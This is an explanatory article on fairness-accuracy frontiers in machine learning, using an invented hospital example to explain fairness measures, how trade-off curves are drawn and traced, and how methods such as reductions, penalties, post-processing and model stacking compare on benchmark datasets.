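# Fairness-accuracy frontiers: how to compute them, how to read them, and what they reveal about the data

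## What a fairness-accuracy frontier is

A fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of best available combinations of predictive accuracy and equal treatment of groups, given the data a model can use. Researchers usually draw it as a curve, where each point represents a decision rule that can't be made fairer without losing accuracy, or more accurate without losing fairness. Hospitals, lenders, employers and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets treatment, credit, a job or bail. The curve lets them see, before choosing a model, how much accuracy they would give up to reach a given level of fairness.

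### Measuring accuracy and fairness

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2023) opens with a hospital whose diagnostic algorithm is right for 90% of patients in a group called Blue and 50% of patients in a group called Red. Most fairness measures can't be calculated from those two percentages alone, so this example uses invented counts that fit them. The hospital has 100 patients from each group, and the algorithm decides who gets treatment. Of the Blue patients, 40 are ill, and the algorithm treats 36 of them and 6 of the 60 healthy ones. Of the Red patients, 60 are ill, and the algorithm treats 24 of them and 14 of the 40 healthy ones.

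| Quantity | Formula within a group | Blue | Red | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group error | wrong decisions / patients | (4 + 6)/100 = 0.10 | (36 + 14)/100 = 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Base rate | ill patients / patients | 40/100 = 0.40 | 60/100 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Treatment rate | treated patients / patients | 42/100 = 0.42 | 38/100 = 0.38 | 0.04 |
| True positive rate | ill and treated / ill | 36/40 = 0.90 | 24/60 = 0.40 | 0.50 |
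| False positive rate | healthy and treated / healthy | 6/60 = 0.10 | 14/40 = 0.35 | 0.25 |

Group error is the average loss among members of one group. Here a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, so group error is the share of decisions that are wrong. A hospital that considers a missed illness worse than a needless treatment could assign the missed illness a loss of 5 under the same definition. The error gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' errors, here 0.40. The base rate is the share of a group whose actual outcome is positive.

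The other common measures compare decisions. Here D = 1 means treatment, Y = 1 means illness and G is the group. Demographic parity requires that groups receive the positive decision at equal rates, so P(D = 1 | G) must be the same for Blue and Red. The hospital's rates differ by only 0.04. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity, which requires equal rates among people who merit the positive decision, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G). The hospital's rates for these people differ by 0.50. In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalized odds, from the same paper, also requires equal false positive rates, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G).

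Papers score equalized odds differently, so a reader needs to know which convention a paper uses before comparing its numbers with another paper's. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) averages the two differences, which gives the hospital (0.50 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) limits each difference separately, so the hospital's violation is the larger of the two, 0.50.

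Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. The first is that an algorithm can come close to satisfying it while treating the wrong patients in one group, as the hospital's does with Red patients. The second is that demographic parity rules out perfect prediction when base rates differ, while equal opportunity and equalized odds always allow it. In the hospital's case, a perfect algorithm would treat 40 Blue and 60 Red patients, so its demographic parity violation would be 0.20, five times the present one.

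### When one rule beats another

Suppose the hospital can choose among four algorithms, with the current one as A. The last column assumes groups of equal size.

| Algorithm | Blue error | Red error | Error gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 70% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 77.5% |
| C | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 76% |
| D | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 64% |

There is no reason to choose A over B, because B has the same error for Blue patients, a lower error for Red patients, and a smaller gap between the two. Liang and colleagues define one algorithm as dominating another if it has no higher error for either group, no larger error gap, and is strictly better on at least one of these three measures. The feasible set contains all pairs of group errors that some algorithm can produce from the given inputs. The frontier is the set of feasible pairs that no other feasible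 pair dominates.

B and C both remain, since moving from one to the other helps one group and hurts the other. D is worse than C for both groups, so it is Pareto-dominated, but Pareto dominance doesn't take the gap between the groups into account. D stays on the fairness-accuracy frontier because its gap is zero. Picking D over C is levelling down, since it doubles the Blue error without helping Red patients.

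Liang and colleagues keep such points because they want the frontier to cover every view that people hold about fairness. They cite a 2007 experiment by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits in which 31% of subjects chose more equal payoffs even though another option was better for everyone. People who feel that way about money might not feel the same about missed diagnoses.

### Two ways of drawing the curve

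The more common plot puts a fairness violation on the horizontal axis and overall accuracy on the vertical one, with each point representing a rule. The slope is the accuracy given up per point of violation removed. Going from B to C, the hospital gives up 1.5 percentage points of accuracy to close 13 points of the gap. Going from C to D, it gives up 12 points of accuracy to close the last 12, which is almost nine times as much accuracy per point of gap.

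Lowering the permitted violation can't raise the best accuracy, because a tighter limit only removes options. *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (2023) describes the curve as running from the most accurate classifier to a completely fair one. Complete fairness is easy to get if accuracy doesn't matter. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that a random classifier is perfectly fair by almost every measure. If the hospital tossed a coin for each patient, it would be wrong for half the patients in each group and have no violation of any kind.

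Along a flat stretch in this drawing, the hospital can reduce the violation without losing accuracy. Only the fairest end of a perfectly flat stretch strictly belongs to the frontier, because it dominates the other points. Wei and Niethammer call those other points weakly Pareto optimal.

The other drawing puts the Blue error on the horizontal axis and the Red error on the vertical one, so better rules lie lower and further left. A 45-degree line from the origin marks equal errors. The vertical distance from a point to that line is the error gap, and the side the point falls on shows which group is worse off. A, B and C lie above the line, where Red patients fare worse, and D lies on it.

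Here a falling slope shows how much one group's error rises as the other's falls. From B to C, Blue patients suffer 8 more errors per hundred and Red patients 5 fewer. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) explains that whether such a change is worthwhile depends on the weight the designer gives each group. A designer who minimises w × (Blue error) + (1 − w) × (Red error) is indifferent between B and C when 8w = 5(1 − w), or w ≈ 0.38. A designer who weights the groups equally prefers B. If 90% of the patients were Blue and the designer weighted by headcount, w would be 0.9 and the preference for B would be even stronger. For this reason, Fallah and colleagues suggest that a designer may want to give a small group more weight than its share of the population.

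Both groups' errors rise from C to D, so no value of w between 0 and 1 makes D the best choice. A designer would choose D only by caring about the gap for its own sake. With a weight of 1 on each group's error and a weight of k on the gap, the weighted sum is 0.48 + 0.12k at C and 0.72 at D, where the gap is zero, so D has the lower sum only when k is above 2. The frontier has upward-sloping stretches only when the inputs are group-skewed, meaning that the same group has the lower error whichever group's accuracy the designer maximises.

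Unlike in the accuracy drawing, a flat stretch is undesirable here. Along a horizontal line, the Blue error grows while the Red error stays the same, so the gap closes only by levelling down.

The drawing that uses overall accuracy doesn't show which group bears the errors, and its accuracy figures change with the sizes of the groups. Algorithm A is 70% accurate when the groups are equal and 86% accurate when nine patients in ten are Blue, even though it would treat any given patient the same way in both cases. The drawing of group errors avoids both problems, but it doesn't show treatment rates, so readers can't use it to check demographic parity.

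### Three curves under one name

An analyst who trains fifty models, plots them and connects the undominated ones has the frontier of only those fifty models. Better tuning or another model might improve on it.

The frontier of a model class covers every model of some kind, such as every linear model, whether or not anyone has trained it, and it uses the errors those models would make on the whole population. No one observes this curve, because no one has data on the whole population. Fallah and colleagues show that when a designer aims for a point on it using a finite sample, the fitted model misses that point. One group's error may go up while the other's goes down, even when the weighted total of the errors barely changes, so the designer gets a different compromise from the one she chose.

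Wang and colleagues define the population frontier as the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach under a given fairness limit, with unlimited data and computing power. With no fairness limit, the frontier ends at the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate rule possible if the true outcome probabilities were known. They use the frontier to divide the trade-off into aleatoric discrimination, which the data distribution fixes, and epistemic discrimination, which comes from how someone built the model. They measure epistemic discrimination as the distance between a trained model and the frontier. If one group's records have far more missing entries, they advise collecting data rather than choosing a more complex model. But more data on a group won't help if the model class fits that group badly.

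Even the population frontier takes the inputs as given. Dehdashtian and colleagues therefore divide the fairness-accuracy plot into three regions: what an algorithm can achieve with the present data, what it could achieve with additional data, and what is impossible with any amount of data. The outer limit depends only on the joint distribution of outcome and group. Suppose the invented hospital's tests become perfect, but it must still satisfy demographic parity. If it treats half of each group, it treats 10 healthy Blue patients and turns away 10 ill Red ones. That makes 20 mistakes in 200, and no other equal treatment rate does better, so accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Under equal opportunity the limit is 100%, because a perfect algorithm already complies.

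Papers do not always state clearly which kind of curve they show. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) presents two versions of its trade-off diagnostic. The first is for a specific model, while the second uses no model and works directly on the counts of right and wrong decisions in each group. Wang and colleagues object that the second version only requires these counts to add up to the right totals, and that a real classifier may be able to produce far fewer combinations. The resulting curve can therefore lie well above anything attainable.

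### Group-blind and group-aware rules

The frontier also depends on whether the designer may use group-aware rules, which can take group membership as an input, or only group-blind rules, which cannot. US law encourages the use of a single group-blind model. Fallah and colleagues note that lawyers commonly read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding different models for different groups, and that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages separate models in hiring.

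Hardt and colleagues use the term "fairness through unawareness" for leaving a group attribute, such as race or sex, out of a model's inputs. They consider this ineffective because other features often predict the missing attribute. A group-blind model can also depend heavily on group data through its training. In the "single model" setting of *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), the model never receives race or sex as an input, but the training procedure uses it to measure how unfair the model is.

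A group-aware hospital can use a different rule for each group and change one without affecting the other. Suppose the best rule for Blue patients alone has an error of 0.08 and the best rule for Red patients alone has an error of 0.27. The hospital can use both, so the feasible set becomes a rectangle whose best corner, (0.08, 0.27), is better for both groups than B or C. Liang and colleagues prove that the frontier is then a single straight segment along which the worse-off group has its lowest feasible error. Here the segment runs horizontally from that corner to (0.27, 0.27), so moving along it is levelling down, because it raises the error for Blue patients without lowering it for Red patients.

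Knowing each person's group cannot shrink the set of options, since a rule need not use that information, but how much it adds depends on the data and on the fairness measure. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and group-specific thresholds on German credit data, with fairness defined by how well off each group of applicants ends up. Shared thresholds could not bring the groups close to equality without a substantial loss to the lender. Group-specific thresholds could achieve equality, but full equality left the lender with less than 75% of its maximum utility, whereas a rule aimed at the worst-off group kept about 98%. Berk and colleagues had earlier found on six datasets that using separate models for each group generally did little to reduce the accuracy lost to fairness.

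### Where the idea came from

The idea of domination goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and economists have long studied the tension between equity and efficiency in areas such as taxation and college admissions. By 2007, personnel psychologists were drawing a recognisable fairness-accuracy curve. Employers combine cognitive tests, interviews and other predictors into one score, and the weights that best predict job performance often lead to low hiring rates for minority applicants. Practitioners used to look for better weights by trial and error. *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2007) replaced this with a procedure that finds, for any attainable level of expected performance, the weights that give the highest rate of minority hiring. US law calls for employers to look for alternatives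 with substantially equal validity and less adverse impact, and the curve shows how much the minority hiring rate could rise if the employer accepted a 1%, 5% or 10% loss in quality.

In machine learning, the idea grew out of work in the 2010s on training models under fairness constraints or penalties. Berk and colleagues varied the weight on a fairness penalty and traced what they called the "efficient frontier" for each of their six datasets. The curves had broadly similar shapes, but the accuracy lost by making models fairer differed so much between datasets that the team warned against general rules. Wei and Niethammer then applied formal tools from multi-objective optimisation. Liang, Lu and Mu developed a general theory of how the inputs shape the curve. The final version of their paper, *Algorithm Design* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* with Kyohei Okumura as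 a fourth author.

A hospital can use such a curve to choose how much accuracy to give up for more equal treatment. It can also ask why it has to give up that much. The loss depends on which features the records contain, how many patients from each group they cover, and whether the recorded diagnoses are right, and a hospital can sometimes improve all of these. So when equal treatment greatly reduces accuracy, what can we infer about the data, and when can we infer nothing?

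## How to trace the curve with trained models

A steep trade-off can come from the data or from poor training, so an analyst has to trace the curve well before using it to learn about the data. The usual way is to train many models that weight fairness differently and keep those that no other model dominates.

### The recipe

1. Choose one accuracy measure and one fairness measure, and decide whether the model may use group membership when it makes decisions.
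2. Split the data into three parts: one for training, one for choosing or combining models, and one for the final test. Little, Weylandt and Allen (2022), in *To the Fairness Frontier and Beyond*, used 50%, 25% and 25%.
3. Mark the two ends of the curve. An ordinary model with no fairness requirement gives the accurate end. A rule that makes the same decision for everyone gives the fair end for demographic parity and equalized odds. It may not close the error gap, though. If the invented hospital treated everyone, it would be wrong about 60% of Blue patients and 40% of Red ones, so for that measure a coin toss is the safer choice.
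4. Choose a range of settings for the fairness limit or penalty and train a model at each. Fifteen or twenty settings are common. Wei and Niethammer advise against spacing penalty weights evenly, because the resulting models often clump together on the plot. They space theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.
5. Measure each model's accuracy and fairness violation on the second part of the data, using its final decisions. Repeat the process with several random splits, because a model can look good on one split by luck.
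6. Sort the models from the fairest to the least fair and go down the list. Keep a model only if it is more accurate than every model kept so far.
7. Join neighbouring survivors by randomising between them, and measure the result on the third part of the data.

Suppose the hospital adds a fifth algorithm, E, with an error of 0.295 for Blue patients and 0.345 for Red patients. Its algorithms, ordered from the smallest gap to the largest, are now D (gap 0, accuracy 64%), E (0.05, 68%), C (0.12, 76%), B (0.25, 77.5%) and A (0.40, 70%). Accuracy rises at every step from D to B and then falls at A, so the hospital keeps the first four and discards A.

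The hospital could randomise between B and C by using B for a random half of its patients and C for the rest. The expected errors are then 0.14 for Blue patients and 0.325 for Red patients, which gives an accuracy of 76.75% and a gap of 0.185, both halfway between the values for B and C. Little and colleagues, who devised the sorting procedure in step 6, warn that randomising can conflict with requirements for transparency and auditing. Two patients with identical records could also get different treatment. A hospital that can't accept randomisation has to choose one of the separate points.

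### Training under a limit

The most direct way to get a point on the curve is to set a limit on unfairness and look for the most accurate model h within it:

minimise error(h) subject to violation(h) ≤ ε

Each value of the tolerance ε gives one point on the curve. Setting ε = 0.05 allows a difference of five percentage points on any dataset. Training is difficult because a small change in a model's parameters usually changes no decisions, but occasionally flips one. Error and violation therefore change in jumps, which leaves no slope for standard training methods to follow.

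Agarwal and co-authors got round this in 2018 with *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, which turns the problem into a series of ordinary classification problems. Each fairness limit gets a multiplier μ, which works like a fine for exceeding it. The method looks for the balance point of

min over Q, max over μ ≥ 0: error(Q) + Σ μₖ × (violationₖ(Q) − ε)

where Q is a random mixture of classifiers. The procedure alternates between two steps. It first raises the multiplier on any limit that the current model exceeds. Then it reweights or relabels the training examples to reflect the new multipliers and trains an ordinary classifier on them. If too few of the ill Red patients get treatment, for instance, missing one of them becomes more costly in the next round. After many rounds, the procedure returns a random mixture of the classifiers it has trained.

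This method works with any learner that accepts weighted examples, which made it a standard baseline. Little and colleagues point out that it uses only one kind of model at a time, so the curve can't be better than that kind of model allows. It also needs a full run for every tolerance. In the tests reported in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024), one run took about 90 minutes, so a curve with 40 points took 60 hours.

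*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses similar multipliers to train reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. It traces a frontier by varying the weight that keeps the tuned language model close to the original. On ambiguous questions from a test of social stereotypes, a demographic parity constraint cut the bias score of the small model Gemma-2-2b from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%.

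### Penalties and the points they miss

A penalty replaces the hard limit with a price:

minimise prediction loss(h) + λ × smooth violation(h)

A λ of zero gives the ordinary model, and larger values give fairer ones. The prediction loss is usually cross-entropy, a smooth measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. The designer also needs a smooth stand-in for the violation. One option for demographic parity is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

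The stand-in can be far from the true violation, which depends on the final decisions. Suppose every Blue patient has a score of 0.45, while half the Red patients have 0.2 and half have 0.7. Both groups average 0.45, so the penalty is zero. But if the hospital treats everyone who scores above 0.5, it treats half the Red patients and no Blue ones. This is why step 5 of the recipe uses final decisions. Little and colleagues argue that if you sweep the whole range of settings, the stand-in only has to rise and fall with the true violation, not match it at each setting.

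The form of the objective causes another problem. Wei and Niethammer observe that it is a weighted sum, and that weighted sums can't find points on non-convex parts of the curve. The table shows how this happens with the hospital's algorithms, giving overall error plus λ times the gap for three values of λ.

| Algorithm | Overall error | Gap | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 2 | Larger shortfall |
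|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.240 | 0.12 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.480 | 0.120 |
| E | 0.320 | 0.05 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.420 | 0.095 |
| D | 0.360 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.135 |

C has the lowest sum when λ is 0.5, C and D tie for the lowest when it is 1, and D has the lowest when it is 2. E never has the lowest sum, whatever the value of λ, although no other algorithm dominates it. On a plot of error against gap, E lies slightly above the straight line from C to D, so at every λ at least one of C and D has a lower sum than E.

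Wei and Niethammer instead use Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the larger of two weighted shortfalls:

minimise max{w₁ × (error − lowest possible error), w₂ × (violation − lowest possible violation)}

The last column of the table applies this with equal weights, taking B's error as the lowest possible. E wins because its larger shortfall is 0.095, compared with 0.12 for C (on fairness) and 0.135 for D (on accuracy). With a suitable choice of weights, this method can reach any point on the frontier, including those that a weighted sum misses. Limiting the gap to at most 0.05 also selects E, the most accurate algorithm within that limit.

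This matters less if the hospital is willing to randomise. If it picks five patients in twelve at random to use C and uses D for the rest, the gap is 0.05 and the error is 0.31, which beats E. Randomising fills every inward bend in the curve this way, so a hospital that randomises loses nothing by using a weighted sum. Chebyshev scalarisation is useful when each person must get a fixed decision.

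Wei and Niethammer tested it on Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records used to predict reoffending within two years. They trained a network at each of 15 weights on each of 100 random splits, for a total of 1,500 networks per task. Each network took about half an hour, so a task needed about 750 hours of computing, although they ran the jobs in parallel. After they removed dominated points, only 44 networks remained for Adult with gender as the group, 33 for Adult with race, and 89 for COMPAS.

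An adversarial method left 13, 9 and 27 non-dominated solutions. This method trains a second network to predict people's group from the first network's scores, and penalises the first network when the prediction succeeds. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of Chebyshev scalarisation, because the two methods also used different fairness terms, and the count of non-dominated solutions used the measure that Wei and Niethammer had trained for. They also report that many different weights led to nearly identical networks, and that many solutions were dominated, probably because training a deep network never finds the exact minimum.

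### Adjusting thresholds after training

Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes how its scores become decisions. In the simplest version, each group has its own threshold:

choose t_Blue and t_Red to maximise accuracy subject to violation ≤ ε

A person gets the positive decision if their score exceeds their group's threshold. This takes much less compute than retraining because the designer trains one model and then searches over the two thresholds.

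For demographic parity, the search is over a single number, t. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, use the theory of the best possible classifier to set the threshold at 1/2 + t/(2p₁) for one group and 1/2 − t/(2p₀) for the other, where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population. With groups of equal size, t = 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4. Raising t can only lower the first group's treatment rate and raise the second's, so repeatedly halving the range of possible values finds the right t. For a million people, this takes about 20 passes through the scores.

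The original method, from Hardt and colleagues in 2016, also lets the designer flip decisions at random. To equalise true positive rates, the hospital could withhold treatment from some randomly chosen Blue patients. This wastes information, because a patient who is almost certainly ill is as likely to lose treatment as a borderline case. A higher threshold would remove only the borderline cases. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) proves that a designer who combines thresholds with random flipping can always get higher accuracy than with flipping alone, for the same violation of equalized odds. The proof assumes that each group's true positive rate rises more and more slowly as the false positive rate grows, which is normal for a good classifier.

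Separate thresholds have a legal and practical drawback, because the decision-maker must know each person's group and act on it. Taufiq and colleagues add that post-processing can treat similar individuals differently. Sakata and Fukuchi cite a 2017 theoretical analysis by Woodworth and co-authors, which showed that post-processing can't always reach the best accuracy under equalized odds.

### One model for the whole curve

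A hospital that trains a separate model for each tolerance has to train again whenever it changes its mind. Taufiq and colleagues avoid this with loss-conditional training. They give the network the penalty λ as an extra input, next to the person's features, and draw a new λ at random during training. The network minimises the penalised loss averaged over all these draws:

minimise over h: average over λ of [prediction loss(h(x, λ)) + λ × smooth violation(h(·, λ))]

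Special layers use λ to rescale and shift the network's internal features, so one network can act as a different classifier for each value of λ. After training, the user varies λ and measures fairness and accuracy at each value to trace the whole curve.

The team compared this method with others on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA's face photographs and Jigsaw's online comments. They built a confidence band around the estimated frontier and counted how many of each method's points fell on the wrong side of it.

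| Method | Computing time for 40 points | Share of points clearly worse than the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalised networks | 67 hours | 2% |
| Reductions approach | 60 hours | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 67 hours | 45% |
| Post-processing (a method called RTO) | 8 hours | 35% |
| Loss-conditional training | 1 hour 45 minutes | 0% |

The saving in time is large. The zero in the last row isn't independent evidence of success, though, because the band came from the loss-conditional network itself. The team also trained two ordinary penalised networks for each of 12 curves, which is a better check. These beat the loss-conditional network on only two curves, both for Adult.

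Sakata and Fukuchi found the method much weaker. They also argue that it needs a bigger network, about twice as wide according to earlier experiments, to match models trained separately.

The paper's own method keeps the threshold search but changes the scores that go into it. Suppose full demographic parity means treating one group only above an illness probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5. A patient with a probability of 0.68 then goes untreated, a decision with a 32% chance of being right. If a slightly looser tolerance lowers the threshold to 0.65, the patient is treated, and the chance of being right rises by 36 percentage points to 68%. For a patient at 0.52, the tolerance would have to be much looser, and the gain would be only 4 points. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest when many people's scores lie just below the threshold that full fairness requires.

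The method, called Guidance to Fairest-Boundary, trains a transformation of the features that moves scores towards that threshold:

minimise (1 − λ) × distance from the fairest threshold + λ × prediction loss

Here λ stays fixed. For each transformation, an inner step fits the most accurate predictor, and an outer step then improves the transformation. The user sets the tolerance afterwards through the threshold search.

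Sakata and Fukuchi scored each method by hypervolume, the area that its points dominate, measured from a corner with low accuracy and high unfairness. A higher score is better. They used demographic parity, five runs and four datasets, including UTKFace, another set of face photographs.

| Dataset | Guidance to Fairest-Boundary | Thresholds alone | Loss-conditional | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
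| CelebA | 0.820 | 0.726 | 0.607 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.649 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.644 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

EPO and FairBiNN train a new model for every point, while the other three methods train once and then adjust. The new method beat the other two adjustable methods on every dataset, but on Adult its lead of 0.016 over thresholds alone was well within the variation between runs (standard deviation about 0.04). Training it takes slightly more computation than training either of them, and it doesn't yet cover equalized odds or more than two groups.

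Loss-conditional training came last on all four datasets here, after coming first in tests by the team that proposed it. The scores differ between the two comparisons, and the tuning may too. Researchers have an obvious reason to tune their own method more carefully, so a new method's lead deserves less weight until someone else has reproduced it.

Chai and colleagues retrain only the last layer of a network. They freeze everything before it, compress the network's internal features to two numbers, and fit a linear rule with a separate constant for each group:

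maximise over w, b₀, b₁: accuracy − λ × violation

The vector w holds two weights, and b₀ and b₁ are the group constants, so each new λ requires fitting only four numbers. If w stays fixed, changing the constants is equivalent to moving the group thresholds. Last-layer retraining therefore includes group thresholds as a special case, but it can also change w. Both methods require each person's group membership.

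The table shows accuracy followed by the violation of equalized odds, both in percent and averaged over three runs. Chai and colleagues measure the violation as the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, so the hospital's algorithm A would score 75 on this scale.

| Dataset | No fairness step | Random flipping | Group thresholds | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6 / 38.9 | 62.3 / 9.9 | 63.6 / 2.2 | 63.9 / 1.0 |
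| Adult | 85.2 / 20.7 | 82.1 / 10.8 | 82.1 / 3.0 | 83.5 / 3.1 |
| CelebA | 82.7 / 26.4 | 79.6 / 11.8 | 80.8 / 5.5 | 81.5 / 3.0 |

Last-layer retraining removed most of the violation while lowering accuracy by less than two points. On a fourth dataset, of drug use in three categories, it cut the violation from 22.6 to 5.0 while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.8%. It clearly outperformed random flipping, but it was only 0.3 to 1.3 points more accurate than thresholds, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The team ran everything on a single graphics card but published no training times.

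### Combining fitted models

An analyst who has already trained dozens of models can often get a better curve by combining them. FairStacks, the method of Little and colleagues, takes a weighted sum of the models' scores and chooses the weights by solving

minimise Σⱼ loss(Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ(xⱼ), yⱼ) subject to |Σᵢ wᵢ × biasᵢ| ≤ τ

where hᵢ is the i-th model and biasᵢ is the difference between the two groups' average scores under it. Biases in opposite directions cancel. If one model favours Blue patients by 0.20 and another favours Red patients by 0.10, a sum with weights of one third and two thirds favours neither. The problem is convex, meaning that any minimum a computer finds is the best one, so solving it for many values of τ is cheap. Unlike randomising, this gives each person a fixed decision.

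Comparing whole curves is awkward because they often cross. Little and colleagues therefore summarise a curve by the average accuracy under it, weighted by how much the user cares about each level of fairness. They define fairness as 1 minus the violation and, in their experiments, count only levels above 0.8. For the hospital, using the error gap as the violation, the best accuracy is 76% for fairness levels between 0.80 and 0.88, 68% up to 0.95, and 64% up to 1. The average is

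(0.08 × 0.76 + 0.07 × 0.68 + 0.05 × 0.64) / 0.20 = 0.702

If the hospital randomises between algorithms, the score rises to 0.726.

Little and colleagues chose the 0.8 cut-off to reflect a threshold that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses for hiring. But that threshold applies to the ratio of two groups' selection rates, while the score uses the difference. Rates of 10% and 25% differ by 15 points, so they would count as fair enough here, even though the lower rate is only 40% of the higher one. Different weights can also reverse a ranking. The team proves that, under standard assumptions about preferences, any user's views match some set of weights, but the proof doesn't show how to identify those weights.

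They tested FairStacks on five datasets, using demographic parity as the fairness measure. The cleanest comparison reweights the trees of a random forest, which normally all count equally. This raised the score from 0.772 to 0.843 on Adult with gender as the group, and from 0.848 to 0.921 on a dataset of credit card defaults. A larger combination that also included the competing fair methods had the highest score on every task. On Adult with gender, it scored 0.866, compared with 0.836 for the best competing method and 0.797 for the reductions approach.

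The larger combination's score of 0.796 for race on COMPAS should be read with caution. It means that accuracy averaged nearly 80% across the fairer part of the curve, whereas Chai and colleagues' network reached only 65.6% on COMPAS with no fairness requirement. The two teams prepared the records differently, and such choices can evidently matter more than the fairness method, so scores from different papers are not comparable even when the dataset has the same name.

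### Which method traces the best curve

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks from six datasets. In every case, they could reach any Pareto-optimal combination of accuracy and equal error rates by post-processing the most accurate model, so the more elaborate methods developed over the years had not produced a better curve.

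Cruz and Hardt trace earlier claims of improvement to two mistakes. Some studies compared methods that started from different base models. If a study applies a fairness method to boosted decision trees and adjusts thresholds on a logistic regression, the trees may account for the whole difference in results. Other studies compared a method that fully equalised error rates with one that only partly equalised them, and credited the second with higher accuracy. They corrected for both mistakes by undoing each model's fairness adjustment, so that the models were comparable, and then applying the same range of tolerances for differences in error rates to each.

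Cruz and Hardt's evidence covers tabular data and error rates. Taufiq and colleagues, who also tested images and text and included demographic parity, found that 35% of one post-processing method's points were clearly worse than the frontier, but that result concerns a single algorithm. In Sakata and Fukuchi's tests, thresholds alone produced fewer poor points than EPO, FairBiNN or loss-conditional training on all four datasets, although the margin on UTKFace was negligible. Only their new method, which uses the same threshold search, did better. The 2017 theorem about equalized odds still holds, but it describes a problem that can arise with some data and did not arise in the tasks Cruz and Hardt examined.

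*Where to Intervene?*, a July 2026 benchmark, reached a similar conclusion for models trained on synthetic records, which organisations generate with added noise to protect people's privacy. Post-processing gave better trade-offs than changing the data or the training. The earlier interventions were more fragile because they fit their corrections to records that differ from the real ones. Results also depended on the program that generated the records.

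Most comparisons draw on the same few datasets. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that a 2023 study of 17 methods used only the five datasets that come with a popular software toolkit, and that a 2019 comparison found results sensitive to how researchers split the data. The 2026 paper applies one post-processing method in eight evaluations, including ones on farm loans, law school records and student performance. FairGround, a 2025 collection of datasets, should make broader tests easier.

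An organisation that may use group membership should therefore first train the most accurate model it can and sweep the thresholds, which takes little more computation than training the model once. It should then train a few models with a limit or penalty as a check. If one of them is clearly above the threshold curve, the first model was probably not good enough, and the curve overstated how much accuracy must be given up for fairness. An organisation that can't use group membership when it makes decisions has to train with limits or penalties, and needs many more runs before it can treat a steep curve as evidence about its data.

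## The best trade-off any model could reach

An analyst needs the population frontier to tell whether a steep trade-off comes from the data or from poor training. When the fairness measure is demographic parity and rules may use group membership, every rule on the frontier gives each group its own threshold for the probability of a positive outcome.

### Where the thresholds come from

Let η(x) be the probability that a person with record x has the positive outcome, where the record includes the person's group. Accepting that person is right with probability η(x), and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − η(x). Accepting instead of rejecting therefore changes expected accuracy by

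η(x) − (1 − η(x)) = 2η(x) − 1

With no fairness limit, the best rule accepts everyone for whom this is positive, so the threshold is 1/2.

Suppose this rule selects group A more often than group B, and the designer wants to narrow the gap. Let λ be the accuracy she will give up for each unit of gap closed. She then maximises

accuracy − λ × (selection rate in A − selection rate in B)

Let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of the population. Accepting a share m of the population from group A raises that group's selection rate by m/π_A. Each acceptance in A therefore carries a charge of λ/π_A, and each acceptance in B earns a credit of λ/π_B. The designer can now settle each case separately, and she should accept when

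- in group A, 2η(x) − 1 − λ/π_A ≥ 0, which means η(x) ≥ 1/2 + λ/(2π_A)
- in group B, 2η(x) − 1 + λ/π_B ≥ 0, which means η(x) ≥ 1/2 − λ/(2π_B)

These are the thresholds in Sakata and Fukuchi's search, which calls λ t. λ is also the slope of the curve. A person at B's threshold has 1 − 2η(x) = λ/π_B, so accepting a share m of the population at that threshold lowers accuracy by mλ/π_B and narrows the gap by m/π_B. Accuracy therefore falls by λ per unit of gap closed, and the same calculation gives λ at A's threshold.

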